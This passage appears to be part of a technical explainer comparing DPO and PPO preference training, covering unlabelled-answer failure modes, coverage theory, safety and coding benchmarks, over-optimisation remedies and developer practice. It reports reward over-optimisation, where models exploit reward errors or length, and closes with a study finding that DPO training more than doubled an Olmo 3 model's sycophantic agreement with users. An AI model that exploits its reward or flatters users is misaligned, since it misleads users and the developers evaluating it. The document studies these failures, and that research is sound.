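PPO keeps sampling answers from the policy it is training. If the policy starts to write strange answers, the reward model scores them, and the KL penalty rises if the reference model would rarely have written them. DPO never samples from the policy, and its loss contains only the probabilities of the stored answers, so training can make some other answer more likely without raising the loss.

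Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simple example. Suppose a model can answer the question about the South African president with "Ramaphosa", "Zuma" or "Mandela", and the dataset contains only one label, marking "Ramaphosa" as better than "Zuma".

| | "Ramaphosa" | "Zuma" | "Mandela" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A policy that DPO allows | 10% | 0% | 90% |
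| The policy from PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If a and b are the policy's probabilities for "Ramaphosa" and "Zuma", the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This is lowest whenever b is zero, so the policy that usually says "Mandela" has the same loss as the one that always says "Ramaphosa". RLHF rules out "Mandela" because its best policy multiplies each reference probability by some factor, and the reference probability of "Mandela" is zero. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO could reach with a fully trained reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO could not reach every policy that minimises it. DPO can therefore arrive at the same exploits as PPO, and at others too.

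The example assumes that the reference model gives "Mandela" a probability of exactly zero, but a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability. The assumption is also a problem for DPO's derivation, because the reward that DPO implies for an answer is undefined when the reference model gives that answer zero probability (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*).

Suppose instead that the reference model says "Mandela" one time in a million. The DPO loss stays the same, because "Mandela" doesn't appear in it. But RLHF's protection is no longer absolute. With β at 0.1, a reward model that mistakenly scored "Mandela" 1.3 points above "Ramaphosa" would make the two equally likely under the best policy. PPO might still be safe in practice, since it would hardly ever sample "Mandela" and so would rarely reinforce it.

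The example also shows only what the DPO loss allows, and training may not end up there. If each answer had its own adjustable score, training on this pair would raise the score of "Ramaphosa", lower that of "Zuma" and leave that of "Mandela" unchanged, so the policy would end up saying "Ramaphosa" nearly every time. In a real network, all the answers depend on the same weights, so an unlabelled answer can become more likely as a side effect, as "Yes" did when Razin and colleagues trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never".

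Xu and colleagues trained small networks on eight prompts and eight possible answers to see whether training produces such side effects. DPO raised the probability of one unlabelled answer from 0.11 to 0.23, so the problem can occur even when the reference probability is above zero. The reward model also overrated some unlabelled answers, but PPO's KL penalty kept the policy from exploiting those errors.

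Even when labels conflict, a policy can minimise the DPO loss while favouring an unlabelled answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives an example in which a pair of answers is labelled twice and each answer is preferred once. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest for any policy that does the same. The policy could give them 50% each, or 1% each and the other 98% to an answer nobody has labelled.

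### How much the labels have to cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that the example from Xu and colleagues relies on unlimited reward errors and labellers who never disagree. They show that DPO can fail even when reward errors are limited and labellers sometimes disagree.

In their version, DPO's implied rewards for "Ramaphosa" and "Zuma" are both too low by the same small amount. The error can't be detected from the labels because the difference between the two rewards is right. If the error is 0.1 and β is 0.1, each answer has only 37% of the probability it should have, and the remaining 63% goes to "Mandela". If β is 1 instead, "Mandela" gets about 10%.

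Song and colleagues analyse the problem in terms of coverage, which is how well the answers in the data represent those a policy might give. They prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, meaning that no possible policy makes any answer more than C times as likely as the reference model does. The guarantee weakens as C grows. A real language model meets the condition, but only with a C so large that the guarantee is useless. For example, if the reference model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of one in ten thousand, a policy that always wrote that answer would make it 10⁴⁰⁰ times as likely.

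RLHF needs coverage only of policies fairly close to the reference model. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the best policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β, which is 40 when R is 2 and β is 0.1. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail as DPO does if the reward model could give an unlabelled answer an unlimited score. But developers routinely clip or rescale the scores, and DPO has no separate score to clip.

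The theory suggests a remedy that needs new answers but no new labels. Song and colleagues kept the DPO loss on the stored pairs and added a KL penalty calculated on new answers from the policy. (They call this HyPO. Yuan and colleagues use the same name for a different method, which changes how DPO uses the reference model.) When Song and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, the penalty reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% to 50.5%.

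They also trained the last few layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct. DPO lowered its score on a general conversation test from 8.10 to 7.75, while the version with the extra penalty scored 8.09. However, Song and colleagues note that PPO has achieved higher win rates on the summaries. The missing penalty therefore probably explains only part of PPO's advantage.

### When the stored answers don't suit the model

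Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on a safety dataset of more than 30,000 pairs, with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They preferred the more helpful answer if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. They started with Llama 2 7B after SFT on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. The dataset's creators released models for scoring safety and helpfulness, which Xu and colleagues used only for evaluation. A helpfulness score of zero matches Beaver, a model from the same creators.

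| | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| Then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Then PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| **With extra SFT on safe answers from the dataset** | | |
| DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO, no pairs with two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| DPO, no pairs with two safe answers either | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |
| Repeated DPO, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
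| Repeated DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |

DPO did badly when it started from the Alpaca model, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the difference between that model's answers and those in the safety data. The extra SFT reduced this difference and raised the share of safe answers by 16 percentage points. Removing pairs with two unsafe answers raised it by another 9 points and made the model more helpful. Removing pairs with two safe answers made it safer still but much less helpful, probably because those were the only pairs labelled for helpfulness.

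The gap between 55.4% and 99.5% is therefore larger than what a careful developer would lose by using DPO. But PPO reached 99.5% starting from the mismatched model, without extra SFT or filtering.

Repeated DPO started from the model with the extra SFT, so it should be compared with the 71.8% for one run of DPO rather than the 55.4%. In each round, the researchers sampled new answers, had a learned reward model label them, and trained with DPO, then used the resulting model as the reference model for the next round. After two rounds, 99.7% of answers were safe, which is as good as PPO. Training on new answers hardly changed helpfulness, though, which stayed well below PPO's.

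The gap was smaller on Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and called the rest ties. Against repeated DPO, PPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 28%.

### Programs that stopped making sense

The most extreme results come from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Xu and colleagues had 34-billion-parameter Code Llama models write 1,000 programs for each problem, tested the programs on the examples in the problem description, and submitted ten for the hidden tests.

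| | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.0% |
| Repeated DPO | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

The DPO run used correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset. After one pass through them, the model wrote meaningless fragments of code and solved none of the problems, down from 15% before training. This collapse shows that DPO can destroy a skill, but not how well a DPO run that avoided collapse would do.

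Repeated DPO also did worse than SFT on APPS, the programming problems that Xu and colleagues used to study PPO's settings. The 34-billion-parameter model solved 34.2% of the introductory problems after repeated DPO, compared with 38.6% after SFT and 44.4% after PPO. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 20.9% after repeated DPO and 29.4% after PPO, which was slightly below the 30.0% it scored after SFT.

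Tests supplied both PPO's reward and the labels for repeated DPO, so inaccurate judging can't explain the difference between their results. Part of the reason may be that the model often produced no correct program to learn from. The researchers sampled five programs per problem, and if all five failed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred answer. Using solutions the model didn't write brings back the mismatch between the training data and the model's own output, which repeated sampling is supposed to remove.

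These results concern programs with checkable answers, so they are weaker evidence about human preferences. Xu and colleagues tuned PPO's settings, but their DPO experiments mainly varied the data and the starting model. Better tuning may therefore explain part of PPO's lead.

### The case for DPO

By contrast, DPO's inventors reported in 2023 that it outperformed PPO. They trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's win rate was 36% and PPO's was 26%, even though PPO had used additional unlabelled Reddit prompts.

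The DPO paper includes a test on writing positive film reviews, in which a classifier supplied the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO could use the true reward directly.

PPO may have been a weak baseline in these experiments. For dialogue, the researchers couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat Pythia 2.8B, a model with no preference training, so they used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough stand-in for PPO. DPO did well with hardly any tuning of β, so the results are better evidence that it is easy to use than that it matches PPO.

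Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model from Ai2, with both methods on the same labels from each of five datasets. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks, grouped into knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The SFT model scored 56.8.

| Dataset | Source of preferences | DPO | PPO |
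|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Volunteers comparing models online | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Stack Exchange | Users' votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Crowdworkers | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | AI | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, but by only 0.7 points on average. The choice of data mattered far more. DPO's scores varied by 6.3 points across these datasets, and DPO trained on any of the other four beat PPO trained on Chatbot Arena. In a wider test of DPO on 14 datasets, scores varied by 9.5 points.

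PPO's advantage was largest in coding, at 2.9 points, while DPO was 2.5 points ahead on truthfulness. PPO also led by 2.3 points on safety, but nearly all of that lead came from the Chatbot Arena dataset, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. Training on their choices lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and 67.3 with DPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods were about equally safe.

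In the wider test, DPO scored almost the same with 9,270 pairs from HelpSteer, an early Nvidia dataset, as with 158,530 of Anthropic's (58.0 and 58.1). HelpSteer's annotators rated several qualities of each answer separately, so each pair took more work, but the dataset probably took less work in total because it had about a seventeenth as many pairs. UltraFeedback, the best-performing dataset, also has separate ratings for several qualities, but they come from AI. Ivison and colleagues found that such detailed ratings mattered more than the quality of the models that had written the answers.

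PPO can also use prompts without labels. Ivison and colleagues raised the score on a school maths test from 46% to 62% by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the test's training set. A broader mix of extra maths and coding prompts didn't help overall. On Llama 3 8B, PPO averaged 58.9 with the mix and 65.8 without it, while DPO averaged 64.1.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Xu and colleagues. The methods perform similarly on chat data that suits the starting model. DPO falls further behind when the stored answers are unlike the model's own or when correct answers are rare.

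### Over-optimising without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but a model trained with it can still give worse answers while its loss improves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes experiments on Reddit summaries with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The experiments used seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops training on a pair once its margin is wide enough. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

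Quality rose with KL divergence and then fell, much as Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. With a weak KL penalty, most runs of the largest model did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. At the same β, the smallest model drifted much further from the reference model and began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO kept the largest model closer to the reference model, with little or no over-optimisation, as its fixed target would suggest.

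A developer who wants to stop training at the peak can't rely on the training figures. For models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly predicted which would write better summaries. The developer has to sample new answers and have someone judge them, even if DPO itself needs no new labels. Smaller models relied more on length as a guide to quality, but adding a length correction to the DPO loss didn't prevent over-optimisation.

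#### Requiring several models to agree

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy that uses the existing labels. They divide the pairs into subsets and train a small set of added weights on each, using a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. To generate an answer, they combine the resulting models by giving each possible answer the lowest probability that any of them assigns it, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.

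Suppose there are two models and three possible answers. Leaving out a correction for each model's overall scale, the calculation looks like this:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lower of the two | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 60% | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| Poor answer | 10% | 39% | 10% | 14% |
| Strange answer | 30% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The first model often gives the strange answer, perhaps because nothing in its subset discouraged it. The second model doesn't make the same mistake because it learned from different pairs, so the strange answer almost disappears. A bias in all the labels would remain, since both models would learn it.

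Nobody can calculate this minimum for every possible text, so Barla and colleagues sample an answer from one model and keep it with a probability that depends on how much less likely it is under the other models. They repeat this until they keep an answer. A faster approximation combines the models token by token.

In experiments that trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback for several passes, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose and then dropped sharply. With two or three subsets, the combined models' win rate rose and then levelled off. At its best, the token-by-token version won 76.1% of comparisons on Llama 8B and 87.2% on Mistral 7B. DPO with an imitation term won 69.7% and 72.4%, and χ²PO, an earlier remedy that penalizes drift more strongly, won 70.7% and 82.8%.

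Barla and colleagues also prove that their method needs data covering only the good policy it is trying to match, rather than every possible policy. But the proof applies to a finite table of prompts and answers, not to a neural network. The method slows generation, and dividing the data among too many models leaves each with too few pairs. Because the method doesn't produce a single set of weights, it can only be the last stage of training.

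### New answers need new judgements

Repeated DPO collects new answers in rounds and online DPO collects them continuously, so both reduce the mismatch. Song and colleagues cite two other studies from 2024 that also found an advantage in sampling from the current policy. One concluded that the best approach combines fresh answers with a loss that, like DPO's, contrasts better answers with worse ones.

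Four rounds with one new pair of answers for each of 30,000 prompts would require 120,000 labels. At the illustrative prices used earlier, those labels would cost $120,000 if people judged the answers and $1,200 if an AI did.

A reward model already trained on human labels is cheaper still, and Xu and colleagues used one. But the policy is then again learning from a score that gets less reliable as the policy's answers change. Repeated DPO also gives up part of DPO's saving, because the developer has to generate answers and keep a judge running.

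### What developers do now

Several developers of open models have described how they combine these methods. Nvidia did so in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026); Ai2 did so in *Olmo 3* (2025); and a Swiss project did so in *Apertus 1.5* (2026). The table also includes the model from the *Index SLM Technical Report*, whose labels came from several sources.

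| Model | Preference training | Source of judgements | Place in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Super, May 2025 | Repeated online RPO, a relative of DPO that uses reward scores | A 70-billion-parameter reward model | After reinforcement learning for reasoning |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, May 2025 | GRPO | Reward model | After reinforcement learning for reasoning |
| Olmo 3, December 2025 | DPO | GPT-4.1, and known differences between models | Before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
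| Nemotron 3 Nano, December 2025 | GRPO | Reward model trained partly on human labels | During reinforcement learning |
| Index SLM, July 2026 | DPO, one pass | Reward model, people, and the model's own refusals | After SFT |
| Nemotron 3.5, October 2026 | RLHF for a teacher model | Reward model, with newly collected preference data | In a separate teacher |
| Apertus 1.5, October 2026 | Online DPO, after offline DPO for the largest model | Qwen3.6-27B, an AI judge | After reinforcement learning |

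None of these developers used DPO in its original form, in which people label all the pairs. Human labels are most prominent in Nvidia's reward models. For Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia trained a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out an assessment of the answers. It trained this model on human comparisons from HelpSteer3, human preferences from Chatbot Arena, and synthetic safety data. For Nemotron 3.5, a newer version compared each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 31B. Nvidia also penalised long reasoning in the reward model to make it cheaper to run.

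Apertus 1.5 used online DPO with an AI judge, which ran on eight reserved computing nodes. The developers trained the 8-billion-parameter model with online DPO alone, and gave the 70-billion-parameter model a round of offline DPO first. Both reinforcement learning and preference training improved the models' handling of long documents, although neither stage included any.

Ai2 used DPO for Olmo 3 mainly to improve the model's abilities rather than to teach it people's preferences. Training the model to imitate the available model-written answers no longer helped, so Ai2 paired those answers with deliberately worse ones from a weaker model. This approach, called delta learning, relies on the contrast between the two answers more than on the quality of either. It needs no judge for each pair, because the developer already knows which model is stronger.

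The shortcut also increased sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model whose DPO data contained 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs based on GPT-4.1's judgements and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during DPO. Training only on the delta-learning pairs produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on the GPT-judged pairs. The increase persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed, which rewarded answers that a program could verify and so may have done little to discourage sycophancy.
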